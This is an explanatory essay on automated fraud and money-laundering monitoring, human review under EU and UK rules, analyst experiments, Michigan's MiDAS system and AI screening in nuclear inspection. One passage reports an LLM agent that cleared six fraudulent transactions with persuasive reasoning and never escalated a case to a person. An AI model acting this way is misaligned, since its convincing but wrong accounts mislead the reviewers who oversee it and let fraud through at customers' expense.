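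But it means that a bank training a model on past cases must rely mostly on its own analysts' decisions. If those analysts habitually reported a certain kind of harmless business, the model would learn to flag it, and new analysts would see the flag as support for the habit. Tosza calls this mislabelling. Threshold sampling has the same weakness because it also depends on analysts' verdicts. A second analyst could catch a careless mistake in the sample but might well share the habit.

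### Article 76(5) of the EU regulation

From 10 July 2027, EU law will leave some of these decisions to a person explicitly. Article 76(5) of the European Union's regulation allows banks to make decisions using automated processes, including profiling and AI, on three conditions:

- The system may process only data that the bank has obtained through its customer checks under Chapter III of the regulation.
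- Certain decisions must be "subject to meaningful human intervention", to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report to the authorities.

The second condition covers decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the bank's checks on a customer. An occasional transaction is one outside an ongoing relationship, such as a transfer by somebody without an account.

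The list therefore doesn't require a person to intervene when software raises an alert about the café, closes that alert or holds the café's transfer. Software could also conclude that the activity should be reported, although a compliance officer has to send the report. A person must intervene if the bank wants to end its relationship with the café or subject it to closer checks.

The gap matters most for payments by existing customers. Article 76(5) requires a person to be involved when a bank refuses a transfer by a stranger at the counter, but not when it refuses one by a customer of 20 years. One possible reason is speed, since banks handle far more payments for account holders than for strangers. A customer whose entire account is frozen for months might argue that the bank has in effect refused to continue the relationship, but the wording does not settle this. The GDPR's restrictions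 on solely automated decisions may help individuals who are seriously affected by a freeze.

Article 76(5) of the regulation does not define a meaningful intervention. But the intervention must ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, and a manager who approves closures from a list of scores would struggle to meet that requirement.

Article 75 provides a related safeguard when banks share suspicions with each other. Members of an information-sharing partnership may exchange AI-generated material only if the process had adequate human oversight. A bank that receives such material must assess it before acting against a customer. Without this rule, one bank's false positive could lead several others to close a person's accounts.

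Tosza concludes that the law offers bank customers minimal protection against automated monitoring, and that decisions based on it lack human oversight, explanations and rights of appeal. This fairly describes alerts and reports, but it is too pessimistic about account closures, for which Article 76(5) will require human intervention and give customers a right to challenge the result. The secrecy around reports may limit how much customers can do with that right.

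### An explanation that leaves out the reason

Article 73 of the regulation forbids a bank to tell a customer that it is assessing, or has assessed, their transactions for a possible report. The bank must also keep quiet about any report it has sent or plans to send, and any money laundering analysis that may be under way. A criminal who learned of the investigation could move the money or destroy evidence.

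This secrecy covers more than the exception in Article 76(5), which mentions only reports. If the bank closes the café's account because of the £28,000, the owner is entitled to an explanation, but the bank cannot say that it investigated the deposits. It might say that the account no longer fits its policies, which is true but of almost no use to the owner.

If the owner earned the cash by selling old kitchen equipment, the receipts could clear up the matter in minutes. But an owner who doesn't know that the deposits caused the closure has no reason to produce the receipts. A job applicant is in a better position when software wrongly rejects them for lacking a qualification, because the employer can say which qualification it wanted.

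Requesting personal data does not necessarily get around the secrecy of suspicious activity reports. According to A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG final amendments to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026), the UK industry group that writes the guidance has revised its advice on handling these requests when a firm has made such a report.

The bank's internal review therefore has to correct errors that an appeal might correct in other fields. The investigator and the nominated officer may be the only people who see both the suspicion and the evidence for it, so an error they accept may never be corrected. They can reduce this risk by getting the customer's explanation before reaching a conclusion. The FCA encourages firms to use contact with customers to update the information they hold about them, and a routine question about the source of recent deposits need not reveal an investigation.

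An ombudsman can review some cases from outside the bank. In 2022–23, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld a quarter of complaints about account closures, which is good evidence that banks close some accounts unfairly. The proportion of all closures that are unfair may differ, because only some customers complain. Those with a strong case may be more likely to complain, but customers who never learned why their account was closed may have given up.

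### Who gets more alerts

Anti-money-laundering rules deliberately treat some customers as riskier than others. UK banks must apply extra checks to certain business involving countries on an international list of high-risk jurisdictions. The FCA considers it good practice to set lower alert thresholds for politicians and other higher-risk customers. If laundering is more common in a group, a lower threshold will catch more of it, but it will also trigger more alerts about honest members.

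In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 100,000 honest customers. The first group has the standard alert threshold, and 1% of its members are flagged in a year. The second group has links to high-risk countries and a lower threshold, so 3% are flagged. Analysts treat both groups alike and wrongly recommend closing the accounts of 1% of the flagged customers in each.

| | Standard threshold | Lower threshold |
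|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful closures | 10 | 30 |

The second group has three times as many wrongful closures even though the analysts are not biased. The same happens in hiring when a fair recruiter chooses from an unfair shortlist. To remove the difference, analysts would have to make fewer mistakes with the second group, for example by spending longer on each of its alerts.

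Banks also check their customers separately against lists of people under sanctions, and a customer who shares a common name with a listed person may be flagged repeatedly. An analyst can usually resolve the match with a date of birth, but the next check may flag the customer again unless the bank records the result and uses it in later checks.

There is less direct evidence about unequal treatment by name or nationality in fraud screening than in recruitment. The European Banking Authority warned in 2022 that banks were turning away whole categories of customers they considered risky, a practice called "de-risking", and that this could affect people such as asylum seekers. This is evidence of exclusion, but it does not show how much comes from software, from analysts or from a management decision that some customers are not worth the trouble. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial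 Crime Compliance* links excessive de-risking to overreliance on technology, and notes that regulators and courts treat alerts as "only a starting point".

The EU regulation addresses discrimination only in part. If a bank uses sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion, Article 76(2) forbids decisions based on those data that would lead to biased and discriminatory outcomes. Under the GDPR, nationality does not count as sensitive data, and a name counts only if the bank uses it to infer ethnicity or religion. Customers may still be able to rely on general equality law, but someone who suspects that their nationality led to a closure would find it hard to prove, because they face the same secrecy as the café owner.

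A bank could check for this by comparing, for each nationality, how many customers receive alerts, how many of those alerts analysts confirm and how many accounts it closes. If analysts confirm a much smaller share of alerts for one group, the threshold for that group is probably too low. The comparison could miss this if analysts are biased and confirm too many of that group's alerts.

### Can software close an alert by itself?

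Some banks use a second model to score the alerts from the first. Analysts can then start with the highest-scoring alerts, or the bank can let the software close the lowest-scoring ones without review. The difference may be small in practice, because if analysts never finish the queue, the alerts at the bottom get no review either way.

Recent documents from American and British supervisors neither clearly approve nor forbid the automatic closure of alerts. The American supervisors have mostly withdrawn detailed guidance. In October 2025, FinCEN and the other agencies said that their answer about deposits near $10,000 should not conflict with banks' use of suitably tailored automated monitoring. They also left in place a 2019 letter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, about a bank's plan to automate certain reports about split deposits.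 Software that reports more readily raises different concerns from software that closes alerts, because an unnecessary report at least reaches someone who can disregard it.

In April 2026, the OCC and two other regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the regulators plan to ask for information on both. The bulletin does not mention automatic closure.

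A rule that FinCEN proposed the same month would encourage banks to use AI. Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026) explains that, when deciding on enforcement, FinCEN's director would have to consider whether a bank had advanced the agency's priorities, for example by using AI effectively. Banks would also have to review the government's priorities and include them in their risk assessments where appropriate, according to FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026). A bank could cite the proposed rule to support automatic closure if it freed analysts for more serious cases, but the bank would have to show that the system was effective.

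American banks now have more freedom but not much certainty about how examiners will treat them. Orman, writing for Bank Director, says the underlying expectations have not changed and examiners would still consider periodic validation sound practice. Banks are also still responsible for validating models they buy.

The UK's guidance is more specific about sorting alerts. If firms use automated methods to decide which alerts get manual attention, the FCA asks whether they can justify this within their overall approach to monitoring. It expects firms to test new systems and considers it good practice to record how they trained and adjusted them. It criticises firms that don't understand what their software is detecting, or why, perhaps because the staff who knew have left. A bank could probably meet these expectations while closing some alerts automatically, if it had good evidence that they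 were harmless.

The FCA has not added much on this point since. In July 2026 it published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. One of the review's seven recommendations is that the FCA should "monitor the transition to autonomous models" and adapt its regulation. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) says that this and other recent publications show increasingly clearly what regulators expect, though they still give only a fairly weak indication on automatic closure. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects a publication on good and poor practice later in the year, and says that the Senior Managers Regime will remain unchanged. That regime makes named executives accountable for their part of the bank, so one of them would have to answer for alerts that no analyst had seen.

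Automatic closure probably does not protect a bank that should have made a report. The US rules require a bank to report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain kinds of activity, and the EU regulation similarly includes "reasonable grounds to suspect". A bank can have such grounds in its files even if nobody has read them, and the café's deposits would look just as suspicious after software had closed the alert.

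A bank can test the second model's decisions by sampling them, but rare errors are hard to find this way. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 200 should be reported. The second model closes 6,000 of them, including six that should be reported. Nearly 5% of the 4,000 alerts left for analysts should be reported, compared with 2% before, which is a good result for most banks. But if the bank checks a random 300 of the closed alerts, it has about a 74% chance of finding none of the six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need to read about 2,400, which would use up 40% of the time it had saved.

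Six missed cases may also be fewer than the analysts would have missed themselves. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that bored employees will overlook the errors of models that are usually right. Analysts who read 6,000 alerts, almost all of them harmless, face a similar problem, and the bank cannot know whether automatic closure is worse than human review until it has measured both.

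## Do fraud analysts improve on the model's score?

Published experiments do not yet show whether real analysts improve on the model's score. The two most relevant experiments tested whether seeing the score improves analysts' decisions, and neither reports how the model alone would have done on the same payments. Studies that compare a model with a team of analysts have used simulated analysts. Newer work mostly tests whether a language model can take over part of the analyst's job.

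### The same three analysts, twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional fraud analysts to judge real payments to an online retailer. The researchers used only payments that a model had scored in the middle of its range, where it was least certain, and chose the sample so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction details alone, then another 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they judged 900 with the score and an explanation, which listed the six details that most raised or lowered the score. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, each generated the explanations for 300 of these payments.

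The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. When the score came with explanations, accuracy was 57% to 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The evidence that the score reduced accuracy is weak, because the fall was significant only at the 10% level and many researchers require 5%.

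Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, studied the same analysts and retailer again in a more realistic setup. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the true share in the middle range. The analysts could escalate a difficult payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work, and they judged 500 payments under each condition. This time, the score made them faster and more accurate.

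| Information shown | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021 experiment (50% fraud)** | | | | |
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 s |
| **2022 experiment (15% fraud)** | | | | |
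| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 57.7–67.3 s |

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial sample may have misled the analysts in 2021. People used to seeing mostly honest payments will approve too many when half are fraudulent. The analysts worked without the score first in both experiments, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the later results. Three people from one company are too few to represent the profession.

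The time saved in 2022 came largely from fewer escalations. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment, and the score cut the share of payments escalated from 5.9% to 2.2%. This drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

The researchers also estimated what the mistakes cost the retailer. They assumed that each dollar of missed fraud costs it three dollars and each dollar of refused honest sales costs it 80 cents on average, since the customer may pay another way or may never come back. By this measure, the analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, not a significant difference. The score helped them refuse fewer honest customers, but they still missed about half the frauds, which cost the retailer more per dollar.

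Compared with the score alone, none of the three explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions, and two made the analysts significantly slower. As a placebo, the researchers also showed explanations made of random details, or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts rated these as poor but performed about as well with them as with real explanations. With real explanations, they reported full confidence in 27% to 36% of decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score. A bank that asked its analysts whether explanations helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

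Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, employed researchers on both teams. This makes the findings more credible, because the company had little to gain from showing that a popular feature did not work.

Automatically approving every payment in the 2022 experiment would have been correct about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition, but it would have let through every fraud. If fraudulent and honest payments were of similar size, approving everything would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue and refusing everything about 20%, while the analysts lost 8.9%. A well-chosen threshold within the middle range might have matched the analysts, but neither team tested one.

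### Deciding which analyst gets the case

The retailer's system sent analysts the cases where the model's prediction was uncertain. This makes sense only if analysts judge those cases better than the model does, and some analysts may be much better than others. In "learning to defer", a second model, trained on analysts' past decisions, predicts which analyst is most likely to judge a new case correctly. The system then sends the case to that analyst, or uses the first model's decision if that is more likely to be correct.

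Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add two practical requirements. The first is that the two kinds of error have different costs. For N cases, the system tries to minimise

average cost = (λ × number of false alarms + number of missed frauds) / N

where λ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud. Their main experiments use λ = 0.057, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 false alarms.

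The second requirement is a limit on each analyst's workload. If analyst j can review H cases in a day, then

number of cases sent to analyst j ≤ H

and every case must go to exactly one analyst or to the model. Without a limit, the system might send everything to the best analyst.

Suppose a missed fraud costs £100 and a false alarm costs £20, so λ is 0.2. Three cases arrive. Analysts A and B each have time for one, and the model decides the other. The model estimates a 10% chance of fraud in case 1, so the expected cost is 0.10 × £100 = £10 for approving the payment and 0.90 × £20 = £18 for refusing it. The model would therefore approve it. Analyst A has a 2% chance of missing a fraud in this case and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, for an expected cost of 0.02 × £100 + 0.05 × £20 = £3. The table shows all the expected costs.

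| | Model | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | £10 | £3 | £4 |
| Case 2 | £12 | £4 | £11 |
| Case 3 | £2 | £1 | £3 |

Analyst A is the best at every case, but can take only one. If the system gives each case in turn to the best person available, A gets case 1, B gets case 2 and case 3 goes to the model, at a total cost of £3 + £11 + £2 = £16. Considering all three cases together gives a better result. Analyst B is almost as good as A at case 1 but much worse at case 2, so B should take case 1 and A should take case 2, which reduces the total to £4 + £4 + £2 = £10. Using the model alone for all three cases would cost £24.

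A bank has to estimate these costs from past decisions, which is difficult because fraud is rare. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) tested this on synthetic applications to open a bank account, with 50 simulated analysts and 300 combinations of workload and staffing. When the team included every type of analyst, choosing among them at random worked better than predicting who would be right. The weighted total of errors was 746 to 768 with random assignment and 765 to 790 with prediction, compared with 918 for the model alone. The researchers suspect that the data contained too few frauds to learn each analyst's weaknesses.

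Prediction did have one advantage, in fairness to older applicants. The model alone wrongly rejected them about three times as often as younger ones. Random assignment widened this gap slightly, while the predictive method that planned each batch as a whole usually narrowed it a little. A bank might therefore have to choose between lower costs and fairer treatment.

The 2024 method got better results with teams of nine simulated analysts. In one typical scenario, weighted errors totalled 4.58 per 100 alerts with the model alone, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the 2024 method, counting a missed fraud as 1. The 2024 method beat an earlier form of learning to defer in five of six scenarios, and the sixth result was inconclusive. The average reduction in weighted errors was 8.4%.

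### What simulated analysts cannot show

In these studies, the researchers decided in advance how good the analysts would be. They took the correct answer for each application and changed it with a probability that depended on the applicant's details and the model's score. In the 2024 study, they also required every analyst to do better on average than rejecting all the alerts. The results show that a system can make good use of such analysts if they exist, but not that banks employ them or that adding people to a model reduces the cost of fraud in practice.

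A simulated analyst also doesn't get tired or begin to trust the score after a month of correct flags. The FiFAR researchers chose how strongly the model influenced each analyst. Varying that influence is useful for testing software, but they say that simulated analysts cannot replace real ones, and that a bank would need its own analysts' decisions to train a working system.

Newer simulations have the same weakness. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that a review typically takes six minutes and that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of frauds in which a criminal tricks the customer into paying. The difference is plausible, since a payment from a stolen account may come from an unfamiliar device, whereas a deceived customer uses their own. But these numbers had no public source, and the simulator's conclusions about staffing depend on them.

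Real analysts might also object to how the system assigns cases. If it sends the hardest ones to the best analyst, that person will make more mistakes and may look worse in a performance review. Alves, Leitão and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts fairly. Those cases would also show whether an analyst's strengths had changed.

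### Language models that investigate alerts

Since about 2025, researchers have been testing language-model agents that gather evidence about a case. In *AMLBench* (2026), for example, a test based on real money laundering on blockchains, the agent starts with a few clues and chooses a query about transfers. It uses each result to choose the next query until it submits an answer.

More evidence does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave an agent 60 synthetic transactions, half of them fraudulent, that were difficult for an ordinary fraud model. The agent could look up the transaction, the model's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It got 39 right, while applying a threshold of 0.5 to the model's score got 43 right.

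The agent disagreed with the model eight times, each time clearing a transaction that the model had flagged as fraud. Two of the flags were false alarms, but the other six transactions were fraudulent. One of the frauds was a large cash withdrawal routed to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent noted that this could be suspicious, but cleared the transaction because it closely resembled a legitimate one. The agent's written reasons were coherent in all eight cases, so a human reviewer who relied on them could easily have accepted the mistakes.

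This small test used an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, so it provides little evidence about what the best current models can do. If the agent's changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still happen about 29% of the time. The lesson more likely to last is that a good explanation is poor evidence of a good decision. The agent never escalated a case to a person, although it could have done so for any of them.

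One way to test an explanation is to change the facts. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, require the language model to cite its evidence and to list separately any evidence that is missing or contradicts its recommendation. The system then makes a small, plausible change to the case and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. For example, if the model's stated reason for closing an alert is that a payment was a salary, removing the employer's name should affect the recommendation or the reasons.

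Language models have done better at the narrower task of matching names against sanctions lists. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), the best method based on them reached 99.0% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 91.3% for the rules previously in use. But even a small error rate matters if it lets a sanctioned person through. In the pilot for *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), a language model sent 10.0% of innocent flagged customers for further review, compared with 13.2% for a simple rule. The model also cleared four (3.6%) of the 112 people who were on a list.

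In the main test, other models compared dates of birth correctly about 98% of the time, while an ordinary rule can do it without error. It makes sense to let a rule compare the dates and use the language model only for what the rule cannot settle. This would save less work than having the model handle the whole alert, but it would remove the risk of the model comparing dates incorrectly.

### Evidence from working analysts

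*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one of the few systems that analysts have used on live alerts. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal money, and uses a language model to explain briefly why each customer looks suspicious. In its first month, three full-time analysts found 89% of its alerts worthwhile, up from 61% with the previous rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That works out to about 269 worthwhile alerts a month instead of 129, and about 33 false ones instead of 82.

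The analysts also said the written accounts made alerts easier to assess. However, the bank changed its detection model at the same time, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the language model. There was no comparison group, and the analysts who decided whether an alert was worthwhile had read the account's argument that it was. Sharma's results suggest that such an account can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

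Other systems draft the reports that banks send to the authorities. In one, *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), several agents combine evidence from different sources into a narrative for an investigator. The FAA Framework investigates credit card fraud in about seven steps per case, and its developers assessed the quality of the evidence and reasoning in 500 investigations. According to Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, neither system has yet provided the most useful evidence, a controlled comparison of reviewers' decisions with and without it.

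Gabani reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three included evidence from human reviewers or users. None reported how long each decision took or how much it cost, or checked whether the model's probability estimates were accurate. The review may have missed some work, and banks have good reason not to publish details that would help criminals. But a bank that wants to buy such a system will find little public evidence of what it would save.

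Sellers' claims don't supply the missing evidence. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software against financial crime, estimates that false alarms take up about 27% of the hours that banks' financial crime teams work, a figure Sharma cites as industry reporting. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show how much of that time an agent would save. An agent that cleared frauds along with false alarms, as Sharma's did, would save analysts' time at the customers' expense.

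A bank could test its alerts using a better trial design from email security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups, each of which assessed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the emails in random order. Another saw them ordered by an AI agent's verdicts, and also saw the verdicts and the reasons for them. The third saw them in the same order as the second but did not know that AI was involved. Comparing the groups separates the benefit of seeing urgent cases first from the effect of seeing the AI's conclusions.

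### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In the US state of Michigan, fraud flags from a system called MiDAS became decisions without any review. MiDAS screened claims for unemployment benefits rather than bank transactions, but the task was similarly to find a small number of frauds among many honest cases.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system, in October 2013. It could run without human intervention, according to a state report cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). Law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that it had replaced human adjudicators. MiDAS sent out questions and then decided whether a payment had been improper, according to a lawsuit described by the Associated Press (2017). In some cases, it approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approval and accused the person of fraud.

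By mid-2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state later checked some of these cases and found that 93% were wrong, though that percentage cannot be assumed to hold for the total. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* puts the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. The state's auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal and that many people had never received notice of the accusation, according to Michigan Public (2016).

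A precision of 7% or 8% is not unusual for a fraud flag. The bank's model in the example of the million payments had a precision of about 8% and was still useful, because analysts could clear the false flags before they harmed anyone. Michigan's flags were about as precise, but the state treated them as proof and demanded money from the people flagged, some of whom faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars.

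Review would have helped only if the reviewers had better information than the software. The Detroit Free Press obtained records showing that a data import fault had often left MiDAS without all the data needed to judge a case. An employee who looked at the same incomplete record might well have agreed with the accusation, but one who phoned the claimant or the employer would have had a much better chance of finding the mistake.

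In autumn 2015, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, FOX 17 (2016) reported. An audit the following April found that the agency still needed to explain accusations more clearly. Claimants had filed a class action in 2015, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

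## Who decides what a flagged signal in engineering data means?

In nuclear inspection, a qualified analyst decides what a flagged signal means, even when software has chosen which signals the analyst sees. An engineer may then have to judge whether the equipment is fit to run. Inspection procedures set out these roles in advance, and both the people and the software usually have to pass tests before a plant relies on them. It is less clear who is responsible for the data that the software screens out and no person reads.

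### Three analysts for one tube

In many nuclear power stations, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator. The tubes keep this radioactive water apart from the clean water that boils around them, so a cracked tube can cause a leak. Inspectors look for cracks by pulling a probe through each tube. An alternating current in the probe's coil induces small currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall. A crack disturbs these currents and changes the probe's signal, but dents, deposits and the plates that hold the tubes in place can change it too.

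Traditionally, a primary and a secondary analyst read the same recording separately, and a resolution analyst settles their differences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used this arrangement when it tested eleven teams on a mock steam generator containing hundreds of artificial flaws. According to the NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009), each team had two resolution analysts, plus an independent analyst from a power company who had the final say if those two disagreed.

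| Primary analyst | Secondary analyst | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Flaw | The resolution analysts reviewed the signal |
| Flaw | Nothing | The resolution analysts settled the disagreement |
| Nothing | Flaw | The resolution analysts settled the disagreement |
| Nothing | Nothing | No further analysis |

Either of the first two analysts can send a signal for further review, so they should find more cracks than one person would. The resolution analysts then remove false flags, but they may also remove a correct one. They do not normally see a crack that both of the first analysts missed.

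The independent analyst made a partial check for missed flaws in 40 of the mock-up's 3,600 tube sections. If a random sample of 40 contained no missed flaws, about 7% of all the sections could still contain one, so a check of this size could reveal a careless team but not an occasional mistake.

The analysts also had to pass written and practical exams on that steam generator. About 10% had to retake the practical exam on one type of data, and all of them passed the second time.

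A flag in this kind of inspection often leads to a new measurement. A fast probe first scans the whole tube at about half a metre per second. A rotating probe then examines the suspicious spots at about 13 millimetres per second, and analysts rely on its more detailed data for the final decision. A recruiter who sees only a fit score has no second source of evidence.

### Software takes over the first reading

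Attempts to automate the analysts' work go back decades. An early conference paper, *Automated analysis of eddy current data*, compared a computer system with human analysts who followed the industry's usual procedures, and reported that the system matched them in speed, accuracy and precision.

Most plants first used software for the secondary reading. Zetec's *RevospECT PRO* (2016), a brochure for one such program, cites a survey by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research organisation, in which over 95% of plants used automated analysis for that reading. Zetec also expected more than 30% of plants to use it within two inspection cycles for the primary reading or for "single-pass" inspection, in which one automated system replaces both the primary and secondary readings.

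Framatome, a French nuclear company, sells its AIDA software for either arrangement. Its 2023 product sheet lists more than 150 uses at over 57 reactors in 19 years. According to the sheet, the software takes one or two seconds per tube and typically requires a third of the usual crew. These are the seller's figures, but they show that software had been analysing tube data for years before the recent interest in AI.

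The older programs mostly follow rules that people write. Argonne National Laboratory tested a widely used one for the NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (2016). The researchers had to set separate rules for the open lengths of tube, the places where plates support the tube, and the thick metal sheet that holds its end. Setting the voltage threshold too low made the program flag harmless signals, and raising it made the program miss some flaws.

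Even a correct flag could leave the meaning of the signal unclear. At one dented spot, one set of rules reported a signal of 1.19 volts from the inside of the tube, while another reported 0.77 volts from the outside, so someone had to decide which surface the flaw was on. For a different signal, the program made five separate entries, and someone had to decide whether they described one flaw or several.

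Using software for both readings also changes how much confidence their agreement justifies. Two analysts may miss the same faint crack, but they will probably not lose concentration at the same moment. Software doesn't tire, but two algorithms may miss the same flaws if their designers had the same kinds in mind. Framatome addresses this by combining several independent methods, including four for data from the fast probe. The NRC warned that software used in place of people may have difficulty detecting new kinds of damage, or other problems such as supports that have moved. An experienced analyst may notice that something looks odd without having a rule for it.

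### Miles of data from the reactor head

Ultrasonic inspection has started to use machine learning more recently. The main example is inspection of the steel lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. The lid has 60 to 80 openings, called penetrations, where metal tubes pass through. A probe sends sound waves into the metal and records what comes back. The tip of a crack produces an arc in the recording, while a crack on the inner surface can interrupt a wave that would otherwise travel straight along the metal.

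Inspecting a typical reactor head produces about four miles of data, most of which looks normal. EPRI Journal reports an estimate, prepared for the NRC, that an analyst needs about 90 minutes to review a single penetration. Analysts work in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down. According to an NRC-sponsored human factors study, interpreting automated recordings is relatively complex, which creates more opportunities for error.

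EPRI described its first field trial of an AI tool for this work in a technical brief, *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022). The trial ran alongside the official inspection at an American plant, and the two teams worked independently. EPRI's team first ran the tool on data from the plant's previous inspection. The tool flagged about 5% of the data, and the analysis took four hours instead of an estimated three days.

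Many of the flags came from a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model at the plant with three of the old data files, checked that it still detected the flaws in a set of benchmark data, and applied it to the new inspection. This time it flagged about 2% of the data, or 463 feet. Reviewing the flags took about four minutes per penetration, or roughly five hours for all 78. A full reading, at 90 minutes per penetration, would have taken one analyst about 117 hours. The AI-assisted team reached the same results as the official inspectors.

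The flags in the trial rarely marked cracks. About 56% came from the boundary of the weld or from mechanical marks on the metal. EPRI considered it right to flag these because only an inspector could properly tell them from damage. About 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube and were model errors. According to the brief, the AI "does not make final calls", and the qualified inspector decides on each flagged indication. EPRI (2026) describes the same division of work.

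### Responsibility for the unflagged data

Inspectors have the final say only on the signals that reach them. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which writes guidance for the nuclear industry, addresses this limit in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). The document distinguishes four ways to use a model.

| How the plant uses the model | What the analyst reads | Who or what covers the unflagged data |
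|---|---|---|
| As an independent check on the analyst | Everything | The analyst |
| To alert the analyst to suspicious areas | Everything | The analyst |
| To select the areas for the analyst | Flagged areas only | The model |
| Alone | Nothing | The model |

ENIQ says that when an analyst reads only the flagged areas, the model takes over responsibility for the rest. But a model cannot answer to a regulator, so in practice the plant that chose it and the inspection company that wrote the procedure would have to explain a crack the model missed. An analyst who had correctly judged every flag could reasonably say that they were never shown the crack.

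For this reason, ENIQ wants proof that a model selecting data for the analyst can detect and locate flaws. If the model also describes or measures flaws, there must be proof that it can do that too, since its output may influence the analyst.

ENIQ concludes that a model needs formal testing, known as qualification, however a plant uses it. Even a model that only checks the analyst's work needs qualification, because the model's and the analyst's readings may not stay independent in practice. EPRI (2025) is more permissive and says that trained staff can use its tool without qualification as a backup, for example when a power company checks its contractor's work.

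The two positions are compatible if the contractor's analysts finish before they see any AI results. But analysts who know that software will check their work may read the data less carefully and rely on the software for part of the main analysis. ENIQ's approach is safer, though it would also discourage plants from adding an extra check that might find something.

### Ringhals

On 3 June 2025, the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a notice in the magazine of the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system, and Wesdyne carried out the inspection. The Swedish Qualification Centre had approved the method under Sweden's existing process for inspections, not under the AI Act's rules on safety components,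 which do not apply yet.

Leif Esp of EPRI called the owner's decision to have the AI screen all the data first "kind of an aggressive first step". The Swedish process normally has an open test, in which inspectors can study the test pieces in advance, and a blind test, in which they do not know where the flaws are.

The blind test at Ringhals had two stages. First, the AI had to flag every known flaw by itself. If it had missed one, the examiners would not have reviewed any data. It found them all, so in the second stage the examiners received the flagged areas and made their own decisions, with access to the rest of the data. Esp told EPRI Journal that everyone who took the test with the AI passed.

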